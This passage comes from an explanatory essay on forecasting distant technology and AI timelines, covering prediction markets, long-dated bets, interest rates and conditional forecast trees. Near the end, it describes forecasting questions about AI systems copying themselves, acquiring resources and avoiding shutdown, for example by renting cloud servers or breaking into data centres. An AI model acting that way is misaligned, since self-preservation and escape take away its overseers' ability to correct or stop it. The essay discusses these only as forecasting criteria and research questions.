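In peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, each person gives only their own report. The organiser uses that report to predict another person's, and pays according to how accurate the prediction is. For example, if one reviewer likes a paper, a second reviewer is more likely to like it too. To calculate the payment, the organiser must already know how common good papers are and how reviewers respond to them, but nobody has comparable knowledge about inventions that do not yet exist.

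People can also earn at least as much by coordinating on a false answer as by telling the truth. For example, reviewers who all reject every paper always match. Gao and colleagues tested a simple form of peer prediction with online workers who played repeatedly and could see what each combination of answers would pay. The workers soon settled on untruthful answers that paid more, and were less honest than a group that received a flat fee. The experiment made cheating unusually easy, and telling the truth required no effort, which favoured the flat fee. Later designs pay the most when everyone is honest, but most need each person to answer many similar questions, and there are few of those about distant technologies.

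When a good answer takes effort, paying people based on how their answers compare with others' can help. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants which of two boxes an experimenter had chosen, and let them do a dull task to get another clue. Participants who bet on which box had been chosen did the most tasks, followed by those who bet on other participants' answers, and then those who received a flat fee. The extra clues made answers more accurate. These intersubjective rewards may therefore be most useful for getting forecasters to do research they would otherwise skip.

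### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method that resembles a prediction market but never needs the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the truth, and each earlier forecaster is paid for improving on the one before. If the previous forecast was *q*, hers is *q′* and the last is *r*, she receives

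*r* × ln(*q′* / *q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q′*) / (1 − *q*))

Suppose the previous forecast was 30% and she says 40%. If the last forecast is 50%, she gains about 0.07 points, and if it is 20%, she loses about the same. If she repeats 30%, she gets nothing. Forecasters who all copy the first number therefore earn no points, which makes settling on an easy number, as in the pandemic example, less attractive than honesty. They could still settle on one, because if everyone else will say 30% whatever she does, the last forecast will be 30% and she will lose points by saying 40%.

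Each forecast is scored against the last one, because the last forecaster has seen all the others. But this gives earlier forecasters a reason to mislead her. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the final few forecasters a flat fee, so that several people with their own information come between the last forecaster and anyone whose pay depends on her forecast. If the organiser wants about 20 scored forecasts and a gap of 10 people, the chance of closing after each forecast should be 1 in 30.

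Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is then each forecaster's best policy if the others are honest, under these conditions:

- Forecasters are rational, do not mind risk, and know this about each other.
- They would all agree if they had the same information.
- Different pieces of information lead a forecaster to different probabilities, so others can work out what she knew.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's information says nothing further about another's.
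- Everyone knows at least something useful, and nobody's information is close to conclusive.

The fourth condition rules out a shared bias. If AI forecasters have all read the same papers and watched the same benchmark results, a misleading result will bias them all in the same direction, and the last forecast will inherit the error. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the usual proof that traders in ordinary prediction markets report honestly relies on the same condition. But an ordinary market eventually pays according to what happened, so a trader who spots a shared mistake can profit from it.

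They ran no experiment and called for tests. Lehmann describes two trials of simpler markets that settle on their own prices. In one, online participants traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and their market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have noticed how their market differed. The other trial had only 78 participants, and its self-settling markets did slightly worse than the ordinary market. After reviewing more than 25 methods of intersubjective scoring, Lehmann called the evidence for them "sparse and weak" and did not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

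### A 23% share reported as a 23% chance

Readers, and even forecasters, can easily misunderstand a forecast of other people's opinions, as a question about AI progress shows. In 2025 the first survey of the expert panel LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario fits best, the survey asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each one then.

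The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected to the wording, and a blogger called titotal helped to persuade the institute that it was an error. In titotal's example, someone believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance of calling it rapid if it isn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

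0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

She should give 36%, although she still believes the probability is 23%. The difference comes from the panel's possible mistakes, which she expects to be mostly false alarms because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely.

The survey asked instead for the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Suppose another forecaster also gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. She should answer 26% if the organiser penalises the squared error, as the institute did, and 10% if the organiser penalises the absolute error.

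Bouchard compared the question to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted again. Nearly all of them will say so, or nearly none, so someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might answer 100%, and someone who thinks 49% might answer zero. Under a squared penalty, their best answers are still 51% and 49%, because the expected share equals the probability of an eruption when the panel is sure to be unanimous and correct. AI panelists are unlikely to be unanimous or correct. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while Bouchard thought the scenario described something close to AGI.

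Respondents may not have done any of these calculations. One of the survey's forecasters admitted to Bouchard that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. If others misread it in different ways, nobody can recover their real beliefs from the 23%.

A co-author of the report, who was not speaking officially for the institute, defended the question. He said that asking about the panel let the institute reward accuracy on a subject with no agreed measurement, and that groups tend to judge better than individuals. He also stressed that most of LEAP's many other questions are easier to resolve. But he accepted that the report should say the question was about the "best matching" scenario, since even a complete halt in progress would count as slow. By 2 December 2025 the institute had also corrected the main error. The report now says the average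 expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario fits best.

One advantage of this question over reciprocal scoring is that the panelists of 2030 will have seen five more years of AI progress, so a bias that everyone shared in 2025 may have worn off by the time they vote. The drawback is that experts must wait five years for a reward, which on the earlier assumptions cuts its value by more than half. A survey could also ask each expert directly for the chance of rapid progress, without scoring the answer, alongside the question about the panel. Readers would then see the experts' own beliefs and how far each expert trusted the panel to recognise rapid progress.

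## Prediction markets and bets on distant dates

An ordinary prediction market pays according to what happens, so a trader can profit by betting against a mistake that other forecasters share. This incentive works well over weeks or months but is much weaker over decades, mainly because traders could be earning interest elsewhere while they wait.

### How a belief becomes a price

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson explained the mechanics with a bet on rain. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it does not. The bank takes no risk, because it will pay out on exactly one. People then trade the coupons. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, that price implies a 32% chance of rain. Most exchanges now use contracts that pay $1, so a price in cents can be read as a percentage.

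Suppose enthusiasts have bid up a contract on a milestone arriving this month to 40 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 25%. She can buy "no" for 60 cents and expect it to pay 75 cents on average, a gain of 25%. Her buying raises the price of "no" and lowers the price of "yes", and she has a reason to continue until "yes" costs about 25 cents. Someone who thought 40 cents was too low would buy "yes" instead.

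To keep a contract's price high and impress investors, a company would have to keep buying from traders who thought it was too high, and would lose money if they were right. Hanson imagines a food company trying to hold down the price of a contract on whether its peanut butter is deadly. Employees who knew the company was bluffing could bet against it anonymously.

The market price is only roughly a probability. Traders who dislike risk or have little money will stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate. A firm that the event would ruin might also buy "yes" as insurance, even at a poor price.

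### Hanson's proposal for science and technology

Hanson complained that universities and journals reward academics for telling a good story, whether or not they turn out to be right. He cited Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, about three decades before other scientists began to take it seriously. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would have had to accept that estimate or risk money to lower it, rather than just ridicule him. As the evidence improved, his children could have sold his bets at a profit.

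Hanson wanted research funders to subsidise markets on questions they cared about. In one of his hypothetical examples, a foundation spends millions on a market on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A laboratory spends about $300,000 to measure the mass, bets on its unpublished result, announces it and then sells its bets for a gain of $400,000. The foundation gets its answer without choosing a laboratory or a method.

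Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that only an experiment can show whether a hypothesis is true, and few traders will have run one. The neutrino example partly answers this, since the market pays for the experiment. But the subsidy has to cover the cost of the research, and the laboratory has to convince other traders quickly or wait for the final verdict.

Hanson's paper inspired a real test. According to an account quoted by Marginal Revolution (2015), the economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues opened markets on whether published psychology findings would hold up, and the markets worked well. A large project was already repeating the experiments, so the traders knew that an answer was coming. The public has also been able to bet on science over a longer period. In 2004, the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the magazine New Scientist offered odds on five breakthroughs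 happening by 2010, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005).

### Markets inside companies

Companies have run prediction markets on their own sales and deadlines, subjects on which employees may know more than managers but have reasons to keep quiet. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest such markets. The last column of the table covers only the questions for which they found an expert forecast to compare with the market's.

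| Company | Questions | Traders | Market's squared error compared with experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2005–2007 | 270 | 1,465 | 27% lower |
| Ford, 2010 | 149 | 902 | 26% lower |
| Koch Industries, 2008–2013 | 1,345 | 57 | 8–9% lower |

Ford's result is the most impressive because the company relied on its experts' sales forecasts to plan production, but a gap that large had about a 10% probability of arising by chance. At Google and Koch, the "experts" were employees who had set the ranges for the contracts, and they may not have tried as hard as Ford's experts.

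Google's traders leaned towards outcomes that were good for Google, most strongly when betting on whether projects would finish on time. After allowing for other pricing errors, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders overpaid for the favourable outcome by about 24 cents per $1 contract. The traders showed no clear bias about demand for Google's products, and on outside news they leaned towards outcomes that were bad for Google. Koch's traders, who mostly bet on outside events such as commodity prices, showed almost no bias.

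Google employees may have bet optimistically to impress their managers. Members of a project's team and their friends bet more optimistically than other people, which fits that explanation. But newly hired employees were also unusually optimistic, which looks more like inexperience, and the prices of good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 percentage points when Google's shares had just gained 2%, which looks more like mood. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think that strategy, overconfidence and inexperience all played a part. Experienced and successful traders bet against the optimism, and by the end of the period it had essentially disappeared. However, most of these questions settled within three months, so traders had many chances to learn.

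Managers can dislike a prediction market even when it is accurate. One Google executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" when employees bet heavily that the company would again fail to fill a senior post. Google had missed that goal for six quarters, but it then changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. The managers may not have wanted an early measure of their own performance. They may also have worried about employees' morale, or about creating inside information that the company would have to disclose to shareholders.

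Google's first market closed in 2011 for a different reason. Schwarz explains in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that its founders had meant it to become a public product, but American gambling law prevented this and the company stopped giving it staff. Schwarz started a second market in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed bets by late 2022. Many managers agreed that it would improve their forecasts but had other priorities. An executive at Google's sister company Waymo said that sharing safety forecasts would defeat his division's aim of restricting such information.

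In 2022 Schwarz ran a forecasting contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Participants predicted when Google would add such models to its products. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT and caught Google's leaders by surprise. Schwarz realised afterwards that executives would have found forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI more useful, and that employees could have made them without embarrassing any Google managers.

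### A market for American spies

The US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. Yet one official estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. No agency would take permanent responsibility for it, and its funding ran out.

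Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as experts' fear of losing influence. Fifty-six percent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Horowitz has written that nearly all of a dozen American government forecasting programmes ended despite promising results.

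There is some dispute about the market's accuracy. On 99 questions, its average error was 30 percentage points, against 42 for the agencies' written reports. But the reports rarely included numbers, so five analysts inferred probabilities from the wording. Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell* that this comparison was not enough to conclude that the market was more accurate.

### Why a 20-year contract can stay wrong

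All these markets mostly dealt with questions that would settle soon. Suppose instead that a $1 contract settles in 20 years, that the exchange pays no interest, and that a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested at 4% grows to $2.19 in that time, so the contract has to more than double her money to be worth buying. If *p* is the chance she gives the event, *i* is the interest rate and *T* is the number of years, the most she should pay for "no" is

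(1 − *p*) / (1 + *i*)^*T*

The table shows what this means for someone who is 99% sure that the event will not happen.

| Years until settlement | Most she should pay for "no" | Highest "yes" price she has no reason to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 cents | 5 cents |
| 5 | 81 cents | 19 cents |
| 10 | 67 cents | 33 cents |
| 20 | 45 cents | 55 cents |

A 20-year contract could therefore show a 55% chance of something that every careful trader considered almost impossible. The price of "yes" could also stay at 45 cents when the event was nearly certain, because even a trader who was 99% sure of it should pay no more than that.

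A trader who counts lost interest would not normally open a 20-year bet. A "yes" and a "no" together cost $1 and pay $1 in 20 years, a payout worth about 46 cents today. At least one side must be betting for another reason, such as fun, insurance or a wish to influence the price. A company that benefits from a high price could hold it at 50 cents, and sceptics would have no financial reason to bring it down.

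### Interest, resale and subsidies

The most direct fix is to pay interest on the stakes, as some exchanges do. If the exchange invested each dollar at 4% and passed on all the gains, the winning contract would pay $2.19 after 20 years, and our trader could profitably buy "no" at any price up to 99 cents. Hanson suggested investing stakes in shares or, for very long questions, in a fund spread across the world economy.

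This is a problem for contracts on AGI, because its arrival could change the fund's value. Suppose a share of the fund will be worth $4 if AGI arrives by the deadline and $2 if it does not, and traders give each outcome a 50% chance. A promise of the share if AGI arrives is then worth $2 on average, and a promise of the share if it does not is worth $1. Traders who care only about money would pay two-thirds of the total for "yes", which a reader might mistake for a 67% chance of AGI.

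Hanson also pointed out that people buy 40-year bonds at age 50 because they can sell them at any time, but bonds pay interest. If our trader buys "no" for 45 cents and sells it two years later, the next buyer still has to wait 18 years and should pay at most 49 cents. That gain only matches what she could have earned at 4% elsewhere. Resale helps much more when the stakes earn interest, because a trader who is right can take her profit as soon as other people change their minds.

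Even then, Hanson expected long-dated markets to be less reliable. Less news arrives each year about a distant event, so there is less money to make from following it closely. A wealthy trader might push the price in one direction and wait for opponents to give up. Traders also have to trust that the bank will survive.

A sponsor can subsidise a market by funding an automatic trader that always offers to buy and sell. Ford and Koch used a version designed by Hanson, which raises its price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Bettors then always have someone to bet against, but they still have to wait for the payout. Suppose the market starts at 50%, the sponsor has limited its possible loss to $693, and the price has drifted to 55%. Moving the price to 1% would tie up about $4,007 of our trader's money for a 99% chance of a $788 profit. At 4% interest, the same money would earn about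 $4,770 over 20 years.

Organisers can also break a long question into shorter ones. Hanson proposed linking a basic question to nearer ones that research could settle, using bets that count only if some other event happens. Some companies have instead settled contracts before the outcome was known, using the market price at that time. In Cowgill and Zitzewitz's example, a question about the price of oil in 2020 pays according to what traders think in 2012. This shortens the wait, but traders then have to predict each other's opinions, as in the self-resolving markets described earlier. Ford switched its market on new car features to this design after about two weeks, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz left the results after the switch out of their analysis.

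### Public markets on AGI

People can now bet real money on AGI, but the best-known contracts depend on what OpenAI announces. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* describes a contract on the American exchange Kalshi that pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. An undated listing showed a 44% chance of this, with a 26% chance of an announcement before 2028 and 15% before 2027. The interest traders lose while their money is tied up cannot explain the 44% by itself. With three or four years left, that loss would deter someone who believed the chance was 1% from betting against a price of up to about 12 to 15 cents, but not a price of 44 cents.

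The rules leave OpenAI free to decide what counts as AGI and when to announce it. The company might announce early to attract investors or delay to avoid regulation, and the price would have to reflect both possibilities. A similar contract on the exchange Polymarket pays if OpenAI "or an official representative" announces AGI by the end of 2026. Greg Brockman's remark in September, described earlier, gave traders reason to argue about whether a personal opinion from OpenAI's president counted as an announcement.

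Few people trade the Polymarket contract on AGI. Around June 2026, Struct, a site that tracks trading, counted 504 traders and $78,000 in total trades, with $9,139 available to trade against. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month had attracted $1.82 million, about 23 times as much. One enthusiast with a few thousand dollars could probably shift the AGI contract's price.

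Employees of AI companies may know when an announcement is coming. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information, and that bets on one OpenAI model release came to nearly $10 million in a week. Insiders' bets can make a price more accurate, but outsiders who expect to lose to them may stay away, which leaves the market thinner. Employees who can influence the date of an announcement could also time it to suit their bets. Inside information is much less useful for a question about 2045, because nobody at the company knows the answer either.

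The play-money site Manifold uses a stricter definition in its market *AGI When?*. Traders bet on when an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which expert questioners try to expose it. An undated copy of the page shows about 1,100 traders and an expected year of 2032. That year is an average and concerns an AI's ability, so it cannot be compared directly with the odds of an OpenAI announcement.

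### Wagers between named people

Two people who disagree can also bet without a market. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, set up the website Long Bets to record such wagers. When it launched in 2002, Wired described the site's purpose as keeping track of a bet for five years or five decades. Bettors donate their stakes and name the charities that will receive them.

The first bet on Long Bets was Kurzweil's bet with Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (2002) records stakes of $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. In the test, human judges have to tell the computer from real people by text.

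The foundation had not announced a winner by late 2026. In an undated copy of Barnett's Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), forecasters gave an AI an 85% chance of passing. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. The Manifold question requires the foundation to declare him the winner, so doubts about how it will run the test may explain some of the gap. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that companies train their AI to be honest and may never build one that lies well enough to pass as human. Kurzweil could then lose even if AI were far more capable than people, unless Kapor conceded.

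Long Bets does invest the stakes, but *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* notes that half of the growth goes to the Long Now Foundation for running the service. If the fund earned 6% a year, the $20,000 would grow to about $44,000 over 27 years, compared with about $96,000 if the charity kept all the growth, so the bettors are paying mainly for a public record of who was right.

Bettors who trust each other can keep their stakes in their own accounts until the bet is settled. In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and several others drew up a bet on economic growth. They adjusted the stakes for inflation but put no money aside, relying on their reputations to make sure the losers pay. Bettors can keep earning interest on their money this way, but it works only for people with reputations to lose.

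Public bets can show when someone has changed their mind. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had bet that AI would progress slowly. On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that they would very probably lose. He said his timelines had been too long and he had not noticed that existing trends, if they continued, would make him lose the bet. People who make vaguer predictions seldom have to admit such a mistake.

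A refusal to bet is hard to interpret. In 2022 the AI researcher Gary Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029, with five tests that included turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer could check. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other people raised the stake to $500,000 within hours and that Musk did not reply. The sum was trivial to Musk, and losing would have brought embarrassing publicity, so his silence does not show that he doubted his forecast.

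### Bets that the doubter pays in advance

A normal bet makes little sense for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because the winnings would arrive too late to spend. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) offered to bet $10,000, adjusted for inflation, that a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028. Grilo suspected that people were declining because they did not really believe in short timelines. One reader replied that anyone who took the bet and expected such an AI to be disastrous would either be dead or have to pay $10,000.

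Grilo answered that a later deadline could make up for the risk. If the believer has a 60% chance of winning by the new deadline, but only an 80% chance of collecting the money after winning, the expected gain per dollar is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08

or $800 on a $10,000 bet. No deadline would help someone who was sure of never collecting.

The reader proposed that Grilo, the doubter, pay $10,000 upfront. In January 2029, if the world still existed and the question was unresolved, the believer would return it plus an agreed amount. An extra $10,000 would match Grilo's original terms, but the reader would consider the bet only if the extra was about $5,000. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar bet in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

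A prepaid bet is in effect a loan. Repaying $15,000 four years after receiving $10,000 amounts to about 11% interest a year, and repaying $20,000 amounts to about 19%. Yudkowsky's terms amount to about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who expects the world to end might do better to borrow from a bank at a lower rate, since a catastrophe would cancel that debt too. The doubter has to trust the believer to save enough to repay a debt that the believer never expects to fall due. Refusing a prepaid bet is therefore also weak evidence of what someone believes.

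### Interest rates and AI timelines

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that expecting transformative AI should affect interest rates by changing how much people want to borrow. People who expect to be much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save now, so lenders would demand a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. The bond market is enormous and always open, so it does not have the thin trading of the AGI contracts.

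Suppose, for example, that without AI the real interest rate would be 3%, so a bond paying $100 in 20 years would cost about $55. Suppose also that an AI boom would make everyone 20 times richer by then, and that people 20 times richer value an extra dollar one-twentieth as much. If investors gave the boom a 50% chance, the bond would be worth only about $29 and the real rate would be about 6.4%. If they gave it a 10% chance, the bond would be worth about $50 and the rate would be about 3.5%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect such a boom, but poor evidence against their giving it a 10% chance, because government borrowing, an ageing population or central bank policy could easily move rates by half a percentage point.

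The argument also assumes that expecting AI would make people save less. A worker who expects AI to take her job might save more, so that she owns shares when her wages disappear. If the owners of AI companies received most of the gains, other savers might not expect to become richer. Real rates could also rise for reasons that have little to do with timelines, such as heavy borrowing by companies to build data centres.

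It is also unclear whether investors who foresee AGI would correct interest rates. They could bet on higher rates by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back after the price fell. They would profit early if other investors soon came to agree with them. If nobody else changed their mind until AGI arrived, they would pay the costs of the bet for years and collect when they were already rich or dead. Fund managers whose clients judge them every year would find that hard to sustain. Investors may also see chipmaker shares as a simpler way to bet on AI.

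## Conditional forecasts and early signs

Nobody can check a forecast for 2045 this decade, but the forecaster can say now which earlier events would change it, and by how much. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose a forecaster says that a milestone has a 56% chance of arriving by 2045 if a working prototype exists by 2030, and an 18% chance if it does not. In 2030, other people can hold her to one of those numbers. If there is no prototype and she says 30% instead of 18%, she has to explain why. Without the earlier statement, she could claim that she had never expected a prototype so soon.

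### Working out the update in advance

Bayes' rule shows where such numbers come from. The forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the milestone will arrive by 2045. If it is going to arrive by then, she thinks there is a 60% chance of a prototype by 2030. If it is not, she thinks the chance is 20%. The overall chance of a prototype is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, and her two conditional forecasts are

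with a prototype: (0.3 × 0.6) / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

without one: (0.3 × 0.4) / 0.68 ≈ 0.18

These two forecasts, weighted by the probability that each will apply, average 30%, which was her original forecast. The weighted average must always equal the original forecast, so good news can't raise a forecast unless its absence would lower it. A promoter who treats every success as a breakthrough and every failure as a minor delay is breaking this rule.

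The same rule limits how much a forecast can rise when a likely milestone is reached. If the forecaster had considered a prototype 95% likely, its arrival could raise her forecast from 30% to at most 0.30 / 0.95, or about 32%.

Conditional forecasts only partly solve the problem of late checking. An organiser can score the 32% chance of a prototype in 2030, when a reward still has nearly half its value on the earlier assumptions. The organiser can't score the 56% chance, which is conditional on a prototype, until 2045, when a reward has about 5% of its value, and can never score it if there is no prototype. A forecaster with something to gain can therefore still exaggerate the link between the two events, but she can't quietly change her estimate of it afterwards.

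### Choosing which events to ask about

Most near-term events are weak evidence about a distant one, so the Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find the more informative ones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and catastrophic risks. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named an event, at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030, that would change this estimate a lot, and gave the new estimate. Assuming the event had happened, they repeated these steps for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of what follows.

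The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria, and eight superforecasters answered them. To rank the questions, the researchers calculated each one's "value of information". If *c* is the chance that the answer is yes, this is

*c* × *D*(yes) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(no)

*D* measures how far an answer would move the forecast. If the forecast goes from *p* to *p′*, then

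*D* = *p′* × ln(*p′* / *p*) + (1 − *p′*) × ln((1 − *p′*) / (1 − *p*))

Dividing the value of information by the value of knowing the final outcome gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the question to settle. For the prototype, *D* is 0.148 for a yes and 0.040 for a no, so the value of information is about 0.075. Knowing whether the milestone will arrive by 2045 would be worth 0.611, so the prototype question settles about 12% of her uncertainty. A question about an event that would raise her forecast from 30% to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would settle about 1.3%.

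McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The answer to the best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and society responding ineffectually, would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.27% for the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test.

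The comparison was somewhat lopsided because McCaslin and colleagues had offered interviewees $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions, while people on forecasting sites choose questions for many other reasons. The sample was also very small, with eight forecasters who made some of their estimates in a minute or less. Still, the result suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which events make good early signs.

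The scores also depend on what forecasters say would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would, which nobody can know before then. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast the extinction question together with four of the indicators. The series runs until July 2100.

The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues consider the method's main drawback. AI may reduce this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. But someone still has to find out which answers would change forecasters' minds.

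### Two groups look for evidence that would move them

Ideally, an early sign would also settle disagreements. Suppose Alice gives a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 and Bob gives 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they would almost agree, whether or not the growth had happened.

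The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions like this after its 2022 tournament. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's views in four months of discussion. The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind.

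*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people who were much more worried about AI. The worried group were mostly researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

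The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas for near-term questions. The organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for longer forecasts, which took about an hour.

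Almost nobody changed sides. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to political and public attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The near-term questions also explained little of the disagreement. The best of them was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding, but would respond to one by raising their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

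Several popular subjects of debate scored zero for the median member of each group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% until 2030. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and AI safety researchers for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind by trusted people would signal surprising new evidence. However, members would give the same answers if they simply deferred to their peers, as in the herding described earlier.

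### Why the near-term questions settled so little

Low starting probabilities explain some of this failure. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, because their current estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of their possible later estimates. The catastrophe question also left 70 years after 2030 in which a catastrophe could still happen or be avoided.

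People may also picture different events when they hear the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a sceptic asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down may imagine something harmless that technically meets the criteria, while a worried participant imagines an AI defying a government. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary could not tell whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant renting space on several cloud services or the much harder task of breaking into secured computer centres. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises the related difficulty that people who see the world differently may not build their forecasts from the same parts.

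Better questions may exist, and several surprises together might shift people's views more than any single one. The study can't rule this out because participants did not forecast combinations. Failing to change an opponent's mind is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars from other adversarial collaborations were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

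The method did make later excuses easier to spot. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The proofs of 2026 probably count, depending on the exact wording. The typical sceptic had said that the risk of catastrophe would be 0.12% if AI did this and 0.10% if it did not. The typical concerned participant had said 20% if it did and about 24% if it did not. Anyone who gave answers like these and now presents the proofs as a vindication of either side is contradicting their own forecast.

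The result is less discouraging for technology timelines than for catastrophes. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics.

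### Agreeing about progress but not about its effects

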